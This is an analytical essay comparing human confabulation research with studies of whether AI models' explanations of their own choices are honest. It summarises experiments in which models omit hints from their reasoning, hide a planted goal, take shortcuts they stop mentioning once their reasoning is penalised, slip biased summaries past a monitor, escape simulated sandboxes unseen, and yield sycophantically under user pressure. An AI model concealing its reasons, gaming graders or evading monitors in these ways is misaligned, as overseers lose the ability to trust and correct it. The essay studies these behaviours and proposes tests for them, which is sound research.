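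*The Character of Confabulation* applies Kopelman's clinical labels to 200 answers that a small reasoning model gave to trivia questions. With reasoning on, the model attempted every question and confabulated on 66%, while with reasoning off it refused 69%. Accuracy was 17% with reasoning and 3% without. The paper classes 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulations because they were confident and elaborate, and 37% as provoked because they were briefer. But Kopelman's spontaneous confabulations are unprompted, and all of these answers were replies to questions. The labels describe the style of the wrong answers and aren't evidence of whether the model believed them.

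Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tried to define the terms more exactly in *Cognitive Dissonance*. Earlier researchers had found that a model's internal activations sometimes indicate the truth better than its answers do, and some had concluded that models lie. Researchers read the activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations alone. In one example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe favours "no".

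Liu and colleagues sorted such disagreements into three kinds:

- In confabulation, the model's answer is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the model's answer is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right.
- In heterogeneity, the model's answers are better on some questions and the probe is better on others.

Liu and colleagues tested two models that were already old by then, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Cases of "deception" were rare in two of the sets and common only in the third, a collection of true and false statements called CREAK, where the probe was also wrong in many cases. GPT-J's own answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 71.0% for the probe. They thought a better prompt would probably have changed the pattern.

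The comparison also favoured the probe because it had been trained on many labelled examples and the model on none. When the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on the same kind of examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets, including CREAK. Combining the probe's verdict with the model's answer often worked better than using either alone. If the probe were reading out a truth that the model represented but did not output, adding the model's answer should not have helped.

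Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks and say they take no position on whether the models had intentions. They consider a confident mismatch necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. They likewise use "confabulation" to mean only that an answer is more confident than the activations warrant, and they apply it to statements about Sting, not to a model's account of why it gave an answer.

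*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a more recent scheme that judges the text instead. Its rubric counts a wrong answer as ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. A model that openly recommends something unethical isn't deceptive either, because it doesn't misrepresent what it is doing. A reply counts as deceptive if the model deliberately arranges true statements to give a false impression, or hides a known and important fact to make a recommendation look safer. These distinctions are sensible and match those between lying, concealment and error in people. But someone applying them has to decide what the model knew, and the reply may not show that.

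### Influences that the written reasoning leaves out

The best-known early study of models' stated reasons is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues. They gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples, and in one version the first option was correct in every example. The models tended to choose the first option, and they argued for it in their written reasoning without mentioning the pattern. In another test, social stereotypes influenced the answers, and the models again gave other reasons.

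Like Nisbett and Wilson, Turpin and colleagues changed one factor and checked whether the answers changed. But the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while the models wrote their reasoning before answering. That reasoning may have helped produce the answer, even though the order of the options had biased the reasoning. The same may be true of some participants in the hiring experiments.

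By 2025 developers were training models specifically to write long chains of reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested how complete these chains were. They gave a model the same question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning usually did not mention the hint.

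Anthropic researchers traced Claude's internal computation as it worked on a hard math problem with a wrong hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, finding intermediate steps that would lead to it, and presented them as an ordinary solution. On another problem, Claude needed the cosine of a large number and described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had taken place. Anthropic compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is giving an answer without caring whether it is true.

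Frankfurt's category is useful here because, unlike confabulation and lying, it doesn't require the speaker to believe anything about what she says. If a model's training rewarded it for giving some answer, indifference may be a better description than honest error. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a method that captures only part of the computation could have missed the cosine calculation.

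None of these experiments shows that a model knew why it had answered as it did. The hint was in the text the model was processing, so nothing like P.S.'s surgery kept it from the system that wrote the reasoning. But the shoppers could also see where the stockings lay without knowing that position had affected their choice, and a model may similarly process a hint without representing its effect. A chain of reasoning that omits the hint is incomplete, but it is false only if it implies that nothing beyond the stated reasons affected the answer. The backwards solution does imply this, since it presents steps the model produced to fit the answer as the steps that led to it.

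### Can models report their own internal states?

Whether a model could have given a better explanation depends on whether it has any access to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such access by putting a known state inside a model and asking the model about it.

To find the activation pattern for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its network, added the dust pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and, if so, what the thought was about. An answer counted only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the word and then identified it correctly. The report had to come first because a model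 that had already started talking about dust might have noticed the topic from its own words.

The best models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, which suggests that its reports of detecting them did not come from a general tendency to say yes.

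Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, which is stricter than the observer test. The model could not have inferred from a general theory of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described that the concept on this trial was dust. The successful trials are therefore good evidence of some access. Lindsey also requires the model to recognise the state before putting it into words, but the experiments give only indirect evidence of that.

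In the other 80% of trials, the model failed in various ways, often by reporting nothing. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied having an injected thought and then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. This looks similar to the patients who denied their paralysis but reached for the middle of the tray, because the information affected behaviour without being reported. Even the successful reports contained details, such as how intense the thought felt, that Lindsey could not check and believed might be confabulated.

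A second experiment comes closer to choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if the model had written it, and then asked about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from just before the word, the model said the word was intentional. This was false, because Lindsey had supplied the word, but the model's answer depended on an internal state that would normally accompany a real intention. The answer is therefore as good a candidate for an honest mistake as any false self-report by a model.

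Neither experiment tests whether a model can identify the causes of a decision. Hurlburt's trained participants could describe an experience without saying why they were having it, and a model may similarly be able to detect the injected concept "dust" but not that a hint swayed it. The mechanism might also be narrow. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the injections put them in an unnatural situation.

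Later work suggests that the 20% reflects how researchers had trained and questioned these models more than a fixed limit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a study by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training taught models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy. The models correctly named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in the training, with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites this as support for its own finding that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. Lederman and Mahowald investigated a less impressive explanation, that the model reports an anomaly merely because the injection makes it assign a low probability to the conversation's text.

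If training can improve such reports, a model's failure to describe its own state may come from how it was trained rather than from a permanent limit on what it can report. That doesn't make the failure deliberate. A person who could learn to notice how an item's position influences her choices, but hasn't yet, isn't hiding that influence.

### Choice blindness in annotators and models

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used the choice-blindness design to test whether people and models would notice if their choice between two replies was swapped. Companies often train models on annotators' judgments about which of two replies is better, and some use other models as judges instead.

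The 50 human annotators, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. On ten trials, they had to justify their choice on a new page that showed one reply, presented as the one they had selected. On four of those ten, it was the reply they had rejected. The page had no letter label or side-by-side view for them to check it against.

The annotators did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, slightly more than the 87% that participants did not report at the time in the original face experiment. One annotator compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

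People had little reason to remember their choices in this task. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, against 50% by chance, so many of the choices were probably close. They were also writing about unfamiliar texts that had no bearing on their lives.

People can also notice a swap without reporting it. The 18 reported swaps came from 11 people, but another nine who had objected to none of theirs described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also referred to the reply the person had originally chosen, much like the traces of the original choice in the face experiment. Wu argues, correctly, that covert detection makes no difference to a company collecting labels, because an annotator who keeps quiet provides the same data either way. But it matters a great deal to whether the explanations were sincere. The 91% is therefore an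 upper limit on how many of them were confabulations.

Wu then tested fifteen language models. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies and, in the main version, explained each choice. In the next message, Wu calmly congratulated the model on preferring the reply it had rejected and asked what made that reply stronger. In a separate condition, Wu identified the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and urged the model to reconsider.

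| Condition | How often the models went along with it |
|---|---|
| False attribution, with the model's reasoning still visible | At most 1.5% in nine models; 4.1% to 33.0% in the other six |
| False attribution after a choice without reasoning | Significantly more often in four models; in DeepSeek-R1, 51.7% instead of 1.5% |
| Correct attribution with open pressure to reconsider | Median of 91.4% across thirteen models |

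Newer models have since superseded all fifteen, so these rates shouldn't be read as a description of current systems.

Most of the models did much better than the annotators, but they had the advantage that their earlier replies stayed in the conversation and were processed again before they wrote the next one. A person would have a similar advantage if she had her own signed note in front of her while the experimenter told her she had chosen the other face. Wu therefore thinks the models were matching text rather than monitoring themselves. The results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this interpretation. The model mostly caught the false attribution when it had a paragraph of reasons to compare it with, but accepted it about half the time when only its choice remained.

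But the bare choice was still in the text, so a model that accepted the false attribution had a correct record of its choice and did not use it. Six of the fifteen models caught nearly all the false attributions whether or not they had given reasons, and one did better without reasons. The claim in Wu's summary that removing the reasoning makes blindness surge to over 50% is true of one model but not of the typical one.

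*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that a model's commitment to an answer depends on whether it can see that answer. The researchers asked models about the latitudes of cities, then let them change their answers, sometimes after advice. Gemma 3 12B changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see the first answer, and 32.5% when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, which may help explain why so many gave way under Wu's pressure.

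In a pilot of Wu's experiment, one reply looks very much like human confabulation. DeepSeek-V3 had chosen Response B and dismissed Response A as unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused, clear and relevant, and criticised B for going off the point. This was the only one of 100 false attributions that it accepted.

Such a reply may resemble that of a participant who has been fooled, but it is hard to dismiss the possibility that the model is more like one who is humouring the experimenter. Most of the models corrected the calm misattribution, so they could clearly find their original choice in the conversation, yet they gave it up when the user disagreed. A model that accepts a calm misattribution may just be giving way sooner. Wu did not repeat Vogel's test with advance warning of the swaps, which would help distinguish a failure to notice from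 a readiness to agree.

The 91.4% figure isn't evidence of confabulation, because in that condition the user described the model's choice correctly and argued for the other one. A model that then switches and gives reasons for its new answer hasn't necessarily made a false claim about its earlier choice. It may be too quick to agree with users, which is a separate fault.

Wu also reports that models were more likely to accept a false attribution when their first preference was weak. This would match the Tübingen finding that people report fewer swaps when they have little confidence in their choice. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had chosen the reply that the dataset's annotators rejected. Disagreeing with those annotators isn't the same as being unsure, especially since another group of annotators agreed with them only 56.1% of the time.

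### When a model leaves out what it could have reported

The mismatches described so far could all occur because a model has no access to its reasons or doesn't use the access it has. Other results are harder to explain this way.

Anthropic mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of pleasing the automated systems that score models during training. The model was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked directly, but the researchers found features inside it that represented those systems' biases. The experiment shows that a model can fail to state a reason that is represented inside it and affects what it does. It provides no information about how often models develop such goals on their own, because the researchers created this one on purpose.

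Google found a similar gap by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized shortcuts, meaning ways of getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop made the model look better behaved than it was.

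Simple ignorance can't explain this change, because the model had written openly about many of its shortcuts before the penalty. Training then made it report them less. A manager who learned to stop mentioning gender because it led to awkward questions would show much the same pattern.

It is unclear whether the model was concealing anything. Training strengthens whatever behaviour avoids the penalty, so it can favour silence about shortcuts without giving the model any aim of hiding them. The model may also have begun to take shortcuts through calculations that its written reasoning no longer reflected. It might then have lost the ability to report them, and its silence would be innocent even though the penalty had caused it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to check whether the model internally represents the shortcut when it leaves it out, and whether its behaviour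 changes depending on who is reading.

Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests designed to tempt it, though it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies how easily monitors can catch a model doing something undesirable. The monitor is typically another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent uses to plan them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

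According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can do this much without writing anything down can also do more work that its written reasoning leaves out, without intending to hide it.

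Recent models are also better at keeping content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Most of the shoppers could not have deliberately left out the influence of position, but a model following such an instruction has to keep some track of what it is leaving out.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of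 the model with its safeguards off.

The models in these tests were following instructions. Like the participants who assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, a model that omits something on request isn't deceiving the person who made the request. The results show that recent models can control what their reasoning reveals, but AISI gives no figure for how often they do so unasked in ordinary use.

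## What the human cases share, and what they imply about models

Researchers found far more evidence of sincerity in some of the five human cases than in others.

| Case | What hid the true cause | Evidence of sincerity | Evidence against it | Did the speaker gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers and students | Nothing physical, but few people suspect such influences | The false reason was often no more flattering than the true one | Some may have wanted to avoid looking silly | Very little |
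| Choice blindness | A secret swap and a weak memory of the choice | People missed some swaps even when told to report them | Many who kept quiet could later pick out swapped pictures | Little, except an easier conversation |
| Split-brain patients | A surgical cut | P.S. could not name words that only his right hemisphere had seen | Few recorded exchanges, and questions that invited a reason | Little, except not looking foolish |
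| Denial of paralysis | Brain damage | Patients tried to move the paralysed hand and passed up easy prizes | Some allowed for the paralysis when reaching for things | Perhaps comfort, though the evidence is mixed |
| Biased hiring | Nothing known, though vague criteria helped | People shifted their criteria even with no choice to defend | A strong motive to look fair | Yes, the preferred candidate and a reputation for fairness |

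The explanations are much alike. When asked for a reason, the speaker gives one that an outsider would find plausible but that leaves out the real cause. A good cover story does the same. The evidence that the speaker was sincere differed in every case, and it never came from the false explanation alone.

The cause of a decision can also be partly hidden from the person explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a choice-blindness study that used a brain-computer interface. Misleading feedback swayed people's reports more when their own evidence about the decision was weak, and people could be very confident in reports that were wrong. They seem to have combined internal evidence with external cues, so a simple division between having access to the cause and having none is too crude for many healthy speakers.

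Whether people gain from a false self-explanation is a poor guide to whether they are being honest, because they almost always gain something. Even everyday confabulation gives people a sense of competence, as Bortolotti describes. But the evidence of sincerity is weakest in hiring, the one case where the gain is large and obvious. That matters for language models because developers reward them for how they answer.

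### Three meanings of "innocent by default"

A presumption of innocence treats a mismatch between stated reasons and actual causes as confabulation unless there is specific evidence of concealment. People who favour this presumption may mean a prior belief that concealment is rare, a rule that anyone who alleges concealment has to show it, or a policy of continuing to trust the speaker until someone does.

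Courts distinguish between a general belief about defendants, a verdict on one of them, and a decision to detain someone before trial. A juror may believe that most defendants are guilty and still have to acquit a particular defendant for lack of proof. A judge may hold a defendant in custody before trial without having decided that he is guilty.

The human research most strongly supports the rule that a false reason doesn't prove concealment by itself, because honest people often give false reasons. *Confidently Deceptive* likewise defines deception by language models in a way that excludes ordinary error. A false reason doesn't prove confabulation either, because that is also a claim about what the speaker believed. Without evidence of sincerity or concealment, the divergence between the stated reason and the actual cause is unexplained.

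Whether to investigate a system depends partly on how bad the possible mistakes would be. Suppose that missing a case of concealment is 20 times as bad as having to carry out an investigation. If an investigation would reliably catch concealment, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of concealment is above 1 in 20. Someone who thinks a system is 93% likely to be hiding nothing would then still be right to investigate it.

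Sincerity also doesn't make a false explanation harmless, as in the case of the manager who believes her own account of a biased decision. In *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, Jefferson (2018) argues that sincere but ill-grounded explanations can do some good, because people try to behave consistently with what they have said about themselves, but that the same features also have moral drawbacks. Those drawbacks would remain under a policy of leaving honest speakers alone.

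### How much a divergence should change one's mind

A hypothetical example helps separate the prior from the evidence. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 AI systems, of which 50, or 5%, conceal their reasons in the situation she is testing. She finds a divergence in 90% of the concealing systems (45) and 60% of the others (570). Only about 7% of the 615 systems with a divergence are therefore concealing their reasons.

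Now suppose that 400 of the 1,000 conceal their reasons. She finds a divergence in 360 of those and in 360 of the other 600, so the probability of concealment given a divergence is 50%.

The divergence has the same strength as evidence in both examples. Its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable it is if the system is concealing than if it isn't, is 90/60, or 1.5. The rule for updating is:

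odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 19, or about 7%. The difference between 7% and 50% comes entirely from the priors.

Research on confabulation is relevant to the 60% estimate. Without it, someone might suppose that only 10% of non-concealing systems would give reasons that diverged from the causes. The likelihood ratio would then be 9, and a divergence alone would raise a 5% prior to 32% and a 40% prior to 86%. Learning that honest speakers often misreport their reasons makes a divergence much weaker evidence of concealment, but it gives no reason to start from 5% rather than 40%.

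More evidence can restore the suspicion. Suppose the auditor runs another test that is positive for 60% of concealing systems and 10% of the others. A positive result is then six times as likely if the system is concealing something.

| Evidence so far | If 5% of systems conceal | If 40% of systems conceal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 40% |
| A divergence | 7% | 50% |
| A divergence and a positive result on the other test | 32% | 86% |
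| A divergence and a negative result on the other test | 3% | 31% |

Two pieces of evidence make concealment very probable with the higher prior, but still less likely than not with the lower one. The bottom row shows that a test that can produce evidence of concealment can also produce some evidence against it, which a lack of further evidence can't do.

The auditor can multiply the ratios only if the other test adds new evidence. If both tests measure whether the model's written reasoning omits a hint, the auditor has counted one fact twice. The auditor also can't assume that the 93% of divergent systems in the first example are sincere. Some may be confabulating, but others may have made an ordinary error or answered without regard for the truth.

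### Why the human studies supply no base rate

To detect a false explanation, psychologists need a situation in which they know what caused a person's behaviour and the person probably doesn't. Stage magicians look for such situations too. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator towards one option and the spectator reports having chosen freely. Because magicians look for such situations, their success rate would be a poor estimate of how often people misjudge their own choices in everyday life.

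Most of these experiments also gave people little reason to lie. The selection therefore favours innocence, because it makes ignorance common and concealment rare. In the hiring studies, people did have a reason to lie, and the experimenters couldn't tell how many believed what they wrote.

People can report how they made their choices much more accurately when researchers study different situations. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or nearby traffic for a home. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

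The average correlation was .80 in one study of homes, .86 in another and .57 for films. These figures come from individual participants, so Smith and Miller's objection to comparing group averages doesn't apply. About half the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still .75 and .82 when those people were excluded.

Morris and colleagues also ran a modern observer test. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer for working out the weights accurately. Observers' correlations averaged about .63 for homes and .32 for films, well below those of the unpaid participants. The participants evidently had some information that was not in the record of their choices.

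The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, and the average guess, .44, was too low. Senior faculty guessed even lower, at .32. It seems that knowing the literature on confabulation can lead researchers to underestimate ordinary self-knowledge.

These figures aren't a base rate for everyday life either, because the attributes were listed on the screen and participants had been told to pay attention to how they chose. Participants were also much worse at identifying how they had combined the attributes, and only 35% to 47% got it entirely right. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate.

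The literature may also make divergence look too common by confusing people's reasons with other influences on them. Sandis argues in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons* that psychologists often do this, and critics of the stocking study make a similar argument. If so, many supposed confabulations are true but incomplete.

The share of honest speakers who diverge therefore depends on what they are explaining. If that share were 20% rather than 60%, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5, and a divergence would raise the two priors to 19% and 75%. Anyone who uses human research to excuse a model's explanation has to say which human situation the model's situation resembles.

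For models, there is no trustworthy base rate of concealment to use instead. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers can be sure a model has a hidden objective only when they planted it themselves. Planted objectives can show whether a test works, but they can't provide a base rate, because the researchers choose what share of the models have them.

### The case against reading intent into models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that researchers have attributed intentions to AI systems on thin evidence. It examines claims that models "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend, and compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

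When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Her trainers thought she had composed a new phrase, but they had no estimate of how often she would produce such a sensible pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

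Summerfield and colleagues see the same gap in studies that gave models hints, where models that had used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning in only 20% to 30% of cases. Some researchers took this as a sign of deception, but nobody had established how often a system with nothing to hide would leave the hint out, which is the figure that corresponds to the 60% in the auditor's example.

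Summerfield and colleagues also discuss a study in which researchers asked a model playing a company's assistant to write favourable comments about the company, and later asked it to report any unethical requests. The model did not mention the comments, and the researchers called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the model may not have classed the request as unethical. They argue that deception requires an agent to keep an accurate view of the facts to itself while giving someone else a false one, and that the study had not shown the model doing this.

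They also consider the objection that any sign of scheming should count because scheming could be catastrophic. They answer that the stakes shouldn't change how one assesses the evidence, because letting them do so encourages groupthink and damages the field's credibility. This is right about belief, since terrible consequences don't make a 7% probability any higher. But the consequences do affect whether 7% is high enough to act on, so a regulator could accept everything in the paper and still order an investigation.

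Whether a baseline is needed also depends on the claim. If a developer promises that its model always discloses what influenced an answer, one clear omission breaks the promise, whatever the model's intentions. The warning against mentalistic language applies to "confabulation" as much as to "scheming", because calling a model's false explanation an honest mistake attributes a belief to the model, which also requires evidence.

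### Explanations learned from text and shaped by reward

Language models learn what an explanation looks like from text that people wrote. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a system optimised for plausibility will produce coherent explanations without access to the causes they describe. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) attributes one kind of self-report to mimicry of how people talk about themselves. If a model has only copied the form of an explanation, we should expect the explanation not to match the model's computation, even without a hidden motive.

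This makes models look more innocent than people, but the difference may be one of degree, because people also learn from others how to explain themselves, which was a large part of Nisbett and Wilson's theory. Human writing is also full of excuses, pretexts and cover stories, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that models could learn strategies of deception from it.

Models also do more than copy. The 2025 paper on introspection accepts another self-report as a modest form of introspection, because the report was causally connected to what it described, the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would behave if circumstances were different. A model's predictions could fit its own behaviour better than the answers it was being trained to give did, even after that behaviour had drifted.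 Such a model has some information about itself that those answers did not supply, so "it only imitates people" is not a complete excuse.

Training models on how their explanations look creates a bigger problem for the analogy, because the shoppers were never trained to give answers an examiner liked. If developers reward explanations that look good, false ones that look good will persist, and reading them charitably means trusting the appearance that training selected for. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning shows the worry is realistic.

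*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an experiment similar to the hiring studies. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model used the summaries to decide on the loans. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. Its summaries got past the monitor, and the discrimination continued.

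Smith and his co-workers, all at Google DeepMind, think this was more probably a reflex than a cover-up. They distinguish tactical deception, in which an agent does something because of what it will make someone else believe, from conditioned deception, in which it repeats what has worked. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may be manipulating its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, conditioning is the better explanation.

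Conditioned deception falls between confabulation and concealment. The speaker may not intend to mislead anyone, but the false account exists because it misleads. A manager might pick up such a habit from her colleagues' reactions, and a reward applied over thousands of training examples could instill it in a model far more efficiently. The research on humans gives no reason to presume that such false accounts are harmless.

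### Whether a model can be sincere

Confabulation requires a speaker who believes what she says. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that researchers still debate whether language models can deceive at all, because intent is so hard to establish. If models have no beliefs, they can neither lie nor be sincerely mistaken, and it would be as wrong to presume that their false self-explanations are honest mistakes as to presume that they are lies.

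Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it will do. We can usually infer what an animal believes from its actions, because we have a good idea of what it wants. But we are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. Its apparent beliefs can also change with the wording of the prompt, and in a plain conversation its only actions are its words.

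A model may also be playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's general character from one contrived scenario. But most users deal with the same character, the helpful assistant. If that character reliably withholds certain reasons, the model's ability to play other characters matters little to them.

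Some of these doubts have weakened as models have improved. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single set of beliefs could account for a model's various outputs. It found that this was not a very useful way to describe early models, but that highly capable ones are coherent enough for attributed beliefs to predict their behaviour well. The paper leaves open whether models really believe anything, and a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that they do.

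For many purposes, it is enough to predict what a model will do, without a theory of its intentions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, remarks that people could see that old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers without having a theory of the machines' intentions. Researchers can instead ask whether information about the real cause was available when the model produced its explanation, and whether leaving it out depended on how a reader would react. Both questions can be tested, and the human experiments suggest how.

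Researchers can also compare what task-performing AI agents say with what they do, as with the memory patients. If an agent gives a reason for choosing a piece of software, researchers can check whether its later actions fit that reason or only a reason it didn't mention.

### Human tests that carry over to models

**Outside observers.** Researchers can give another model the record of a system's choices and ask it to infer the reasons, as Morris and colleagues did with people. If the system describes its own reasons more accurately than the observer does, it probably has inside information, and a later omission is harder to attribute to ignorance. If it does no better, the test provides no evidence of inside information, but the system might still be withholding some. The observer should be about equally capable, since a much stronger model could outperform the system just by reasoning better.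 Lindsey points out that accuracy alone isn't enough, because a model may correctly call itself a "transformer-based language model" only because its developers trained it to.

An omission due to ignorance should stay much the same whatever the speaker stands to gain. If it appears only when disclosure would hurt the speaker, concealment becomes a more likely explanation. Shkolnikov tried changing the incentives for two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played Alpha, an automated trader that had received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. A questioner then asked whether Alpha had received non-public information before the announcement, and Shkolnikov measured the probability the models gave to a false "no".

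Telling Alpha to maximise its returns increased Gemma's preference for the false answer by 12 percentage points when a denial protected the profits, and by 3 when a denial forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A model simply pursuing profit should have become more truthful when lying cost money. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell short. The instruction may have had its effect partly by suggesting a certain kind of character.

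People might still be sincere even if incentives clearly affected what they said, since the debaters' private beliefs also shifted towards the side they had to defend.

Shkolnikov also varied what Alpha's manager knew. In one version the manager had seen the tip, so a denial could not fool her, and in the other she knew nothing about it. The payoff was neutral. Gemma's preference for the false denial was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

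The tip was in the text in both versions, so ignorance of it can't explain the difference. A result like this should count heavily against a presumption of innocence. But the averages hide a strong effect of wording. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. The models were also playing a role Shkolnikov had given them, and they were denying a fact rather than misstating the cause of a decision.

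Researchers could apply this test to the studies of hints by telling a model in one version that its reader approves of using the hint, and in another that its reader considers it cheating. If the hint changes the answers equally often in both versions but the model mentions it only to the approving reader, the model could evidently have reported it to the other reader too. Its silence there would point to concealment or a conditioned habit. To tell these apart, researchers could signal the reader's attitude in ways the model is unlikely to have met in training. A habit tied to familiar cues should then stop matching the reader's attitude, just as the dog goes on whining when its owner is sceptical.

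In the choice-blindness studies, people often didn't say what they had noticed until an interviewer asked. Smith and colleagues report that asking a model whether it has just lied can work very well, because models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it. But a model's confession is harder to interpret than a person's, because the question becomes part of the text from which the model generates its answer.

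Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When asked later, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread across all ten. When Shkolnikov had written a particular choice into the conversation, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, which shows that they could report a choice that existed.

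A model may likewise construct its later explanation from the transcript. *Confidently Deceptive* asks models how likely an answer is to be true and how firmly they would defend it. Comparing the two ratings might show that a model is willing to defend an answer it doubts, but the ratings are self-reports too. A follow-up answer is more informative if it contains something the transcript doesn't, just as BM's statement that she had been paralysed for several days was better evidence than a bare admission.

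Researchers can also include a decoy, as Maier did with his useless hint. A model that reports being influenced by the real hint but not by the decoy has shown some access to the cause, while one that reports being influenced by both is probably agreeing with whatever it is asked. Unlike psychologists studying shoppers, researchers can copy a conversation and ask each copy a different question, so that earlier questions don't affect later answers.

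Comparing copies of a model also guards against mistaking an accident for concealment. Models pick words partly at random, so a single false explanation may be an accident. Shkolnikov found that when the settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, and most of the false answers came from models that had given the true answer a higher probability. A concealed reason should be missing from explanations repeatedly, and more often when disclosing it would matter.

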